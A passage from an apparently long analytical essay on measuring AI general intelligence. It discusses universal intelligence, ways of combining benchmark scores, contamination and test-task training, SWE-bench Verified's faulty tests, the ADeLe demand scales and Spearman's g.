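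Gurevich's objection to Chollet's formula, that program lengths depend on the programming language, also applies to universal intelligence. There, the language is set by a reference machine, an idealized computer that runs the programs. A task's weight depends exponentially on its program's length, so if changing the machine alters that length by 20 bits, the weight changes by a factor of about a million.

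If another reference machine describes the second game in 2 bits and the first in 3, the weights in the example swap, and the agent that always presses right beats the one that always presses left. The agent that adapts still comes first with 0.35, so the measure might at least reliably favor agents that learn.

Leike and Hutter show that it isn't. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and any other leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. Suppose that pressing left leads to hell, and that the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. The agent that adapts presses left first, so it scores less than 0.001, while the agent that always presses right scores more than 0.999 even though it cannot learn.

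More generally, Leike and Hutter show that for any strategy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI, a theoretical agent too demanding for any real computer, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine but can score close to the lowest on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

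Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that rankings can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. They may be right, because the machines in the proofs are strange. Using one is like setting an exam in which 999 of 1,000 questions are the same trick question, and Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily machines imitate one another, but found that the calculation has no stable answer. A tester could narrow the choice of weights by accepting only machines that are easy to translate to and from a standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

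### The human range and the claim that nothing is general

Chollet explicitly limits the scope to tasks that people can learn. Legg and Hutter regard such a limit as a bias and want a measure that is not centred on humans. They accept that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some machine learning programs, because much of the brain is specialized for human senses. Chollet's scope makes this result much less likely, but a system then gets no credit for mastering problems that no human could learn.

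In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence should be called general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but humans are highly specialized. In his view, we handle the physical world and other people well but are bad at chess compared with computers, and we seem general to ourselves only because the problems we can think of are the ones we can grasp.

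Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that, because of the No Free Lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he argued that brains are extremely general, because their architecture could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He thinks the same is true of AI foundation models. He also found it remarkable that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

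LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary. He treated the optic nerve as a million fibres, each either on or off. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer is a rule that assigns yes or no to each pattern of a million bits, and the number of such rules is 2 raised to a power with more than 300,000 digits. If a brain has 10¹⁴ connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, the number of possible brains is at most 2 raised to a power with only 16 digits. Brains can therefore carry out only a vanishingly small share of these tasks.

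The arithmetic is right, but it gives every rule the same weight, as the No Free Lunch theorem does. Nearly all these rules assign yes and no at random to patterns that look like static. People's inability to learn them is hardly a limitation, because nobody will ever need to. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is so generous that an ordinary computer with enough memory meets it if somebody supplies the right program. Allowing unlimited time and data also removes the difference between a good learner and a bad one. LeCun similarly argued that a trained person with endless pens and paper could carry out any computation but would be hopelessly inefficient at most of them. Neither standard would help a tester compare two AI systems on problems that people have, within realistic limits on time and data.

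### One set of scores and several verdicts

People who agree on the tasks may still disagree about how to combine the results. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 ten scores. Multiplied by ten to make percentages, they range from 0 for long-term memory storage to 100 for mathematics and for reading and writing. The next table combines these scores in five ways and does the same for GPT-4.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
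|---|---|---|
| Average without memory storage | 30% | 63% |
| Plain average | 27% | 57% |
| Average with half the weight on memory storage | 15% | 32% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, the other nine components share half the weight. GPT-5 averages 63.3 on those nine, and half of that is about 32. Someone who thinks lasting learning is half of intelligence should therefore say GPT-5 is about a third of the way to AGI. Because GPT-5 has two perfect scores and one zero, changing the weights alone could produce any total from 0% to 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the components equally to emphasize breadth, and say other weightings could be reasonable.

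The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes the product zero, so a system that stores no memories would get zero overall even with perfect scores in the other nine areas. Taking the lowest score as the overall score would also give zero, but it wouldn't reflect how well the system did in the other areas.

The choice between these rules is partly factual, because it depends on how real work uses the abilities. Suppose each job needs just one of the ten abilities, jobs are spread evenly among them, and a score is the chance of success at such a job. The plain average is then the share of jobs the system can do. If instead every job needs all ten abilities and one failure ruins it, the chance of success is the product of the scores (assuming failures are independent), and a system that scores zero on any ability can do none of the jobs. Most work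 is somewhere between these two cases. For example, looking after a client for a year requires remembering earlier weeks, but translating a letter doesn't.

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every component, so none of these rules can put GPT-4 ahead, whatever the weights. But the geometric mean and the lowest score are the same for both models, so those two measures would have shown no progress between 2023 and 2025. Here the choice of rule has much more effect on how far GPT-5 appears to be from the goal than on which model ranks higher.

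### The coherence measure

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects to the plain average because strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. It instead combines many kinds of average, using a formula in which a number, *p*, controls how much strengths can offset weaknesses.

$$A_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s* stands for the scores and *n* for the number of scores. When *p* is 1, *A* is the plain average. As *p* approaches 0, *A* approaches the geometric mean, and when *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. The coherence score is the average of *A* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

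GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. For GPT-5, the calculation gives 58% when *p* is 1, 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and 0% at −0.5 and −1. The 58% total is one point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues give, but this hardly matters, because starting from the ten published scores gives about 23% instead of 24%.

A more serious problem is that the paper reports a geometric mean of 16%, when the true value is 0. The formula is undefined for a score of zero if *p* is negative, so the paper replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using one-millionth of full marks with the ten published scores gives a geometric mean of about 15%, close to the published figure. One-hundredth would give 39%, and one-trillionth would give 4%. There is no evidence for choosing one replacement over another, since all of them stand for a system that stored nothing.

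The coherence score has the same sensitivity. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage instead of 0%, its plain average would have risen by a tenth of a point, but its coherence score would have risen from about 23% to about 36%. The paper considers raising memory storage to 30% while the other scores stay the same. It reports a substantial gain and treats this as a merit, because improving the worst ability should help most. By its formula, the coherence score would rise to about 54% and the plain average to 60%. Such large jumps may well reflect a real bottleneck, but they also make the coherence score depend heavily on grading the weakest ability accurately, and two careful graders could easily differ by a point or two out of 100.

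As evidence for the measure, the paper notes that 24% is closer than the plain average of 58% to the scores of GPT-5 models on ARC-AGI-2, a harder edition of Chollet's puzzles. Those scores were about 18% and 10%, depending on the version. The paper also compares GPT-4's 7% with a score of about 6% on a difficult set of reasoning tasks. These matches are weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and someone could have found an easier test that matched the plain average.

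The same choice arises inside each component. When the paper combines GPT-5's results within each component by a geometric mean, the score falls from about 60% to nearly 0% for hearing, from 40% to nearly 0% for vision, and from 70% to 19% for reasoning. The paper concludes that even 24% is probably too high, and it acknowledges that no single number, including its own, can fully capture general intelligence.

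### Measuring generality separately

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They say that people who test for intelligence usually assume three things: that we want systems that can do many things, that some fixed set of tasks will always be the right one to test, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They keep only the first assumption. In their example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first assumes that only handball and badminton matter and builds a robot that fails at polo. The second looks for one underlying athletic intelligence and finds that no single setting suits all three sports. The third aims for good results across all the sports and does best. The example assumes its conclusion, since the second engineer fails only because Dhar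 and colleagues stipulate that the sports make incompatible demands.

They also compare models' results on Chollet's puzzles with the same models' results on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The models that do better on the puzzles are not always the ones people prefer. This is a good reason not to use puzzle scores to choose a chatbot, but a weaker objection to the puzzles as a test of intelligence, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or length.

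Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from an environment in which each task has a probability. These probabilities act as weights. A tester who follows the definition can update the tasks as people's needs change, an advantage over a fixed battery. But the tester needs a representative sample of tasks, and someone has to decide what the sample should represent.

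An average also doesn't show which tasks a system fails. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails easy ones at random. To distinguish them, Dhar and colleagues use a method that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2021. The tester arranges tasks by difficulty, *h*, and plots the share that the system solves at each level, *ψ(h)*. A system counts as general if its successes are concentrated among the easier tasks and drop off sharply after them, and as specialized if its successes are scattered. In Dhar and colleagues' version, generality is 1 divided by the spread *S*, which is calculated using *h̄*, the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves.

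$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2 \, \psi(h) \, dh$$

Three invented systems show what the formula does. The tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 20.

| System | What it solves | Average | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Everything up to difficulty 10, nothing harder | 50% | 9.1 | 0.110 |
| Patchy | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 50% | 18.3 | 0.055 |
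| Strong | Everything | 100% | 25.8 | 0.039 |

The formula separates the first two systems, which a plain average can't do, and it favours the steady one. A user would probably agree, because a system is easier to rely on when its failures are predictable. But the strong system gets the lowest generality of the three, although it solves everything the other two solve, because the formula gives a wide spread to any system that succeeds over a wide range of difficulty. The generality score is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how much the system can do, and is best compared between systems of similar ability. A measure of how suddenly success drops off would treat the steady and strong systems alike.

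The tester also needs one scale of difficulty for all tasks. Dhar and colleagues say difficulty should rise with the resources needed to solve a task, but those resources differ between solvers. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, so a person and a machine could each appear to have uneven abilities on a scale designed for the other.

### Verdicts without a common measure

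*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares the DeepMind levels, the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's tests without trying to find one correct measure. It argues that they are "three quantities" rather than "three estimates of one quantity." It then asks whether each family of definitions would support the claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

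| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Supported |
| Place on a scale of capability levels | Not supported |
| Profile on human-style mental tests | Not supported |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | Not supported |
| Economic substitution for human workers | Undecided without evidence on jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is unfit for such verdicts | No verdict given |

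A single author chose, sorted and applied the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and the paper says that others still need to test the method. Newer systems might get different verdicts. The disagreement between definitions depends less on the author's judgement, because definitions that measure different things can easily give different answers about the same system. The paper compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. People keep disputing these because the words both describe and praise, and more evidence about what systems can do won't end the dispute. The paper therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from its verdict, and who has the authority to certify or revise it.

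That advice is sensible for a government about to adopt somebody else's definition, but the paper may overstate how much of the disagreement is about values. Whether a system can remember a correction from last week is a question of fact, and people who give memory different weights can agree on the answer. For that they need a profile, which lists separate scores without a total. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing one beside their own total.

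A buyer who knows the work can decide how much weight to give each score in a profile. GPT-5's zero for memory storage matters to a firm that wants to use an assistant for years, but a firm that translates letters can ignore it. If testers also rate what each task demands, they can use a profile to predict which tasks a system will succeed at.

A profile can't settle every comparison. No weights are needed to rank GPT-5 above GPT-4, because GPT-5 scores at least as high on every ability. But if one system is better at reasoning and another at memory, their profiles don't show which is more general, and two readers may reach opposite conclusions by weighting the scores differently in their heads. A trend over several years is also harder to see in ten lines than in one. Legg and Hutter value a single scale because researchers who change a program want to know whether it got better.

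A profile also has the problem of averages, because each entry combines several results. GPT-5's 4 out of 10 for vision consists of 2 out of 4 for perception, 2 out of 3 for producing images and video, and 0 out of 3 for visual reasoning and scanning a complex scene combined. A longer profile would show these scores separately, but fewer people would read it.

Some decisions also need a yes or no answer. A contract or a law may take effect when a company builds AGI, and a court can't tell from ten separate scores alone whether that has happened. Whoever drafts the document has to choose the tasks, the weights and the passing mark, and would do better to write them down than to rely on the word "general".

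## Whether broad scores show ability or preparation

A contract that sets a passing mark for general intelligence can list only some of the tasks the parties care about. They have to hope that a system that passes will do about as well on the rest. That hope is reasonable if the score comes from an ability, but a system that was prepared for the listed tasks may pass and then fail at tasks outside the list.

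### Three ways to raise a score

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model that has seen the questions may answer from memory. Even without contamination, a developer can raise a score by training the model on similar tasks, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice test. The developer can also run many benchmarks and publish only the flattering results.

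Adding benchmarks to a battery dilutes the effect of contamination, unless every added benchmark is on the public web too. If one benchmark out of ten has leaked and the leak raises its score by 30 points, the average rises by 3 points. With one leak in a hundred benchmarks, it would rise by 0.3. But suppose practice with multiple-choice questions adds 7 points on any multiple-choice benchmark. If all the benchmarks are multiple-choice, the average rises by 7 points whether there are ten of them or a hundred. Adding tasks reduces the effect of practice only if the new tasks are different enough that the same practice doesn't help with them.

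Broad batteries also help prevent selective reporting, provided that someone other than the developer chooses the benchmarks. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports scores for several language models on 16 benchmarks before and after reinforcement post-training, which rewards good answers. One model's average on the four mathematics benchmarks rose from 40% to 57%, while its average on all 16 fell from 35% to 33%. A developer who published only the mathematics average would appear to have made a much better model.

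That model's largest loss was on TabFact, a test of whether statements about tables are true, where its score fell from 64% to 7%. Guessing would get about half of the answers right, so the model had probably stopped answering in the form the grader expected, and may still have been able to read tables as well as before.

### The same preparation for every model

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried to find out how much of the progress in scores came from training on tasks similar to those in the tests. They don't regard such training as cheating, and compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organizers let everyone do it instead of banning it.

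The experiment covers 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. Base models have been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because developers' reports began to mention practices that amount to preparing for the tests at about that time. Some developers put instructions and answers into the pretraining data. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark results to choose between different mixtures of data, which can suit a model to the tests even if the mixture contains no test questions.

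Newer models often have more pretraining as well, so the comparison has to account for the compute used. The researchers fitted this equation to the scores.

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* its pretraining compute, *r* the score from random guessing, and *c_e* the amount of compute above which scores start to rise above guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The key number is *θ*, the newer models' lead over older models with the same pretraining compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math problems.

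The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models led by half a point on each test, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing before the training, gained far more from it than the newer ones.

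To check whether so much training was hiding a real difference between the generations, the researchers created a gap themselves. They trained copies of older models on the practice material, and the copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When they trained both groups further, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each test. So preparation alone can produce a gap of the size they had found, and equal preparation can remove nearly all of it. This makes preparation the most likely explanation for the original gap, but doesn't prove it, because most developers don't publish their training data.

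### Knowing more or handling the format better

The newer models could still have owed their lead to memorized test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues tested this by changing the format. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists four lettered answers and the model picks a letter. In a cloze test, the prompt leaves out the list, and the tester checks which of the four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. They used both formats on MMLU and two other benchmarks, HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and ARC Challenge, a set of school questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC.

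| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, cloze | Lead, multiple choice | Lead, multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

A model that had memorized the answers should have done better in both formats. The newer models were clearly ahead of the older ones only when they had to pick a letter, so they were better at multiple-choice tests but probably didn't know more. Training on similar tasks therefore seems to have affected these scores more than contamination did.

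The result resembles the comparison between Systems A and B, in which B started far behind and caught up after practice. A tester who looked only at raw scores would have dismissed the Pythia models, all of which did no better than guessing. After the extra training, they did about as well as Qwen 1.5 models with the same amount of pretraining, which had looked clearly superior before. But the extra training included a hundred thousand practice questions, so the adjusted scores measure what a model can do after a lot of practice rather than how efficiently it learns.

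The results also give some support to test batteries. After equal preparation, models with more pretraining still scored higher, and the fitted equation accounted for about 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores. Preparation explains why newer models beat older ones trained with similar amounts of computing, but not why models with more pretraining beat models with less, so something that grows with general training is also raising the scores.

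These results are for models from roughly 2022 to 2024. The researchers report similar findings for 36 models with instruction or chat training and for five more benchmarks, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026. Repeating it would be difficult because outsiders can't freely retrain a model whose weights are secret, and developers now do so much training after pretraining that another hundred thousand questions might not make two models equally prepared.

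### Seen problems and faulty tests

More recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug or feature request that programmers resolved in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix that passes tests it can't see. By early 2026, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

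OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes two defects in the benchmark. The first is faulty tests. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. In 26 others, the tests check for changes that the description doesn't mention. In one case, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one.

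The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so a model at 81% would have little room to improve. The slow progress may therefore have been due to faults in the test rather than models no longer getting better at programming.

The other defect is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them can be solved only by adding a parameter with a specific name, which the description doesn't require. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material on every problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce details of some problems or of the original fixes, sometimes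 word for word. In one case Gemini did this when given only the problem's identification code.

Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two effects don't simply cancel out, because memorization helps more when tests are faulty than it would in a sound benchmark. If a test demands a function name that the description doesn't mention, a model that works from the description will fail, while one that has memorized the original fix can pass. OpenAI says that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but doesn't estimate how many points this adds, and a model may remember some of the 500 problems without remembering most of them. A score of 80.9% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of how well a model fixes ordinary bugs.

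OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro. Here a developer is choosing its own benchmark, but OpenAI has published its reasons, and the research organization Epoch AI also labels the old benchmark "Flawed" on the page *SWE-bench Verified*. Questioning models in the same way revealed fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

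### Fresh questions of a familiar kind

OpenAI also wants more benchmarks with tasks that experts write in private. A model can't answer new tasks from memory, but its developer can still prepare it for tasks of that kind.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes training tasks for models that work through a computer's command line. It reports a careful check for copied test items, which compared all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks and looked for exact matches, near-duplicates and paraphrases. The check compared full instructions so that it would not miss a copied passage in the middle of a long task. But the training is meant to make models better at command-line work, and several of the benchmarks test exactly that, so even with no copied items, a high score afterwards would still partly reflect practice.

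Changing the format of old questions can show the effect of practice, but it doesn't rule out memory. The cloze version of MMLU revealed how much the newer models had gained from practice with multiple choice, but a model could still have remembered the facts. To rule out both, a tester needs new tasks of a new kind, and it is difficult to decide which kind.

### A museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no benchmark can measure general ability, even within a single field such as vision or language. They take their title from a children's book in which Grover, the *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After seeing all its rooms, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

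Raji and colleagues think ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks, have the same problem as the museum. Each is a finite collection that particular people made for particular purposes, but researchers treated success on it as progress towards vision or language understanding in general. They still think a benchmark works well for a specific practical job, such as recognizing speech, because one can check whether the test resembles the job. Nobody can make that check for "understanding", because there is no definite job to compare the test with.

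Raji and colleagues also object to how researchers choose benchmark tasks. Researchers tend to collect whatever data are at hand, whereas one would expect a test of general ability to use tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of the abilities involved. Raji and colleagues cite Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many researchers had competed to build the best iris or mushroom classifier, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

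The test batteries from Hendrycks and colleagues and from DeepMind partly answer this objection, because their lists of abilities come from research on cognition. But someone still has to choose the tasks for each ability.

Supporters can also reply that a sample can be informative without being complete. A poll of a thousand voters provides a good deal of information about an election with millions. If a system succeeds at half of 100 tasks drawn at random, the standard error of that result, a common measure of its uncertainty, is 5 percentage points. With 400 tasks it is 2.5 points, even if there are infinitely many tasks to draw from. Dhar and colleagues make a similar argument from learning theory, claiming that testing on *n* tasks instead of one shrinks the possible gap between measured and true performance by a factor of about √*n*.

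This is a good answer to the claim that a finite test can't tell us anything about an infinite set of tasks. It is a weaker answer to what Raji and colleagues say about actual benchmarks, which are not random samples. A poll of whoever is easiest to reach doesn't become representative when it gets larger. Developers can also see public benchmarks in advance and prepare for them, much as candidates could visit voters beforehand if they knew whom a pollster would call. The standard error doesn't measure either problem.

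### Rating the demands of each question

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that results on one set of tasks can predict success on others, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They point out that an average score is a poor guide to any single question. If a model gets 79.8% on a mathematics competition, someone using only that average would predict the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

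They therefore started by rating the questions. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0, for no demand, up to "5 or more". Eleven cover mental work such as logical reasoning, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it. A question about a story character who is wrong about where her marble is might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. A nineteenth rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

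GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using a description and three examples for each level of each scale. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then reached a consensus, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

The ratings offer some support for Raji and colleagues. The questions came largely from recent AI research, but most of the 20 benchmarks required no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable ability on most of the other scales. Adding more benchmarks of this sort would enlarge the battery without covering the neglected abilities much better.

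Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and worked out a profile for each. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they used only questions that demanded no more on any other scale, and fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, this average would drop below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same. The profile therefore depends much less than an average on how many hard questions a test includes.

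A profile also helps predict which questions a model will fail. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands 4, however much it knows about the subject.

### How well the predictions worked

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each model to predict from a question's 19 ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with two programs that worked from the question's wording. One was a language model specially trained for this purpose, and the other used numerical representations of the words.

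A predictor's score is the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| What was new to the predictor | Ratings | Trained language model | Word representations |
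|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the trained language model. They had an advantage on new benchmarks, where the predictor that used word representations was slightly worse than a coin toss. A model's average score, used as a predictor, gets exactly 0.5, the same as a coin toss, because it gives every question the same chance of success. On new benchmarks, the chances predicted from the ratings were also closer to the actual success rates, with an average difference of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

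These numbers come from the March 2025 preprint. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

The study is good evidence that success on new questions follows a pattern that people can understand. If each benchmark score reflected only preparation for that benchmark, the ratings from some benchmarks could hardly have predicted results on others. But in the last row of the table, the benchmarks were new to the predictor and not necessarily to the language models, whose developers may well have trained them on similar questions. If a developer had prepared a model for all 20 benchmarks, the model's successes could still follow the demand ratings, and the predictor would work just as well. The scale for unusual questions partly allows for familiarity, but GPT-4o had no access to any model's training data and could judge only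 how common a question seemed.

The predictions were also less reliable for the strongest model. Their score fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery had too few very hard questions to show where such models fail, and that more varied tasks would improve the predictions. That seems plausible, and it also means that a battery has to keep getting harder to remain useful for predicting what the newest systems can do.

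### Which new tasks a score predicts

A high average predicts fairly reliably that a model will do well on new questions of the same kind and format, provided it has not memorized the old ones. Whether the score came from ability or preparation matters little for this prediction, because preparation also helps with the new questions.

The average score is less reliable when the subject stays the same but the format changes. On MMLU, the newer models' advantage nearly disappeared without the lettered answer choices. For a new set of written questions with checkable answers, a profile of a model's abilities, combined with the demands of each question, is a better guide than the average. It predicts moderately well which questions the model will get right, at least for models from 2024 and early 2025.

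None of these experiments covers work that lasts for weeks, depends on feedback or has no agreed right answer. Zhou and colleagues used only text questions, few of which required interaction. The experiments also don't test what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, since MMLU, GSM8K and the 20 rated benchmarks were public. A model could do well on all of them and still be a poor bookkeeper after three months at a firm with unusual rules about travel expenses. The firm would learn more by testing the model on 100 of its own past expense claims, which no developer has seen, than on another 100 public benchmarks.

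## Whether the common factor in test scores is the ability to learn

If an AI system that did well on one kind of work always did well on the rest, a firm could skip testing it on the firm's own expense claims. This is roughly true of people, because their scores on different mental tests share a common factor, g. If g were the ability to learn, an ordinary battery would measure that ability even if none of its tasks involved learning. Chollet and the supporters of batteries would then have much less to disagree about, provided that the common factor in AI systems' scores was the same as g in people.

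### Extracting a factor from school results

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations between children's results in different school subjects. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they show no tendency to rise or fall together. All of Spearman's correlations were positive, even for subjects as different as mathematics and music, and psychologists have since found the same pattern with many kinds of test.

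Spearman treated each result as the sum of two parts, a general factor that affects every subject and a specific factor that affects only that subject. A subject's loading is its correlation with the general factor. If two subjects share nothing except the general factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. Extracting the factor means finding the loadings whose products come closest to the correlations in the data. In Spearman's data, the loadings are 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.75 for mathematics and 0.65 for music.

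| Subjects | Correlation | Product of loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Classics and French | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Classics and mathematics | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Classics and music | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| French and mathematics | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| French and music | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics and music | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The product of each pair's loadings is within 0.02 of the pair's correlation, so one factor is enough to explain these six correlations. Larger sets of tests usually need more factors, because some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than their loadings predict. That is why Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory includes narrower abilities below g.

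Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for, which is 92% for classics and 42% for music. The average for these four subjects is 67%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40% to 60% as the usual figure for modern batteries of human tests. It uses a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that accounts for the most variation. Percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable. Even with five completely unrelated tests, the first principal component would account for at least 20% of the variation.

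### Three explanations of the same correlations

Spearman thought the factor was a single general ability, which he later compared to mental energy that the whole brain draws on. Other psychologists have suggested that it is the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. If they are right that one ability affects scores on all the tests, it could be the ability to learn or something else that makes learning easier.

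Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. He imagined the mind as a huge number of independent bonds, with each test using some of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 36 bonds, and if people's strengths in the bonds vary independently and by the same amount, the two scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Since this holds for every pair, a factor analysis will produce a strong general factor with a loading of about 0.77 on each test. A test of learning would have a similar loading simply because it also uses 60 of the bonds.

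In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, called mutualism, in which growth in one ability promotes growth in others. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading, and reading enlarges her vocabulary. Abilities that were unrelated at first then become correlated as children develop. On this account, learning produces the correlations even if all children are equally good at learning.

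Direct evidence for mutualism is disputed. Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese primary school children three times and concluded that fluid intelligence and associative learning (the ability to remember which things go together) strengthen each other over time. In reply, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* argues from simulated data that their results don't establish this.

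All three theories predict positive correlations, so the correlations alone can't show which is right. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity that almost everybody accepts, from psychological g, a single capacity that explains the regularity. Thomson and van der Maas accept psychometric g but reject psychological g. Finding out whether g is related to learning requires measuring learning and comparing it with g.

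### Gains from practice

The obvious way to measure the ability to learn is to test people, let them practise, test them again and subtract the first score from the second. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow compared gains from practice with scores on intelligence tests, and discussed the results in *The Ability to Learn* (1946). *Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed* (Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2009) lists his work among the early studies that found little or no relation between learning and general ability. This result was awkward because one original purpose of intelligence tests was to assess how well pupils could learn.

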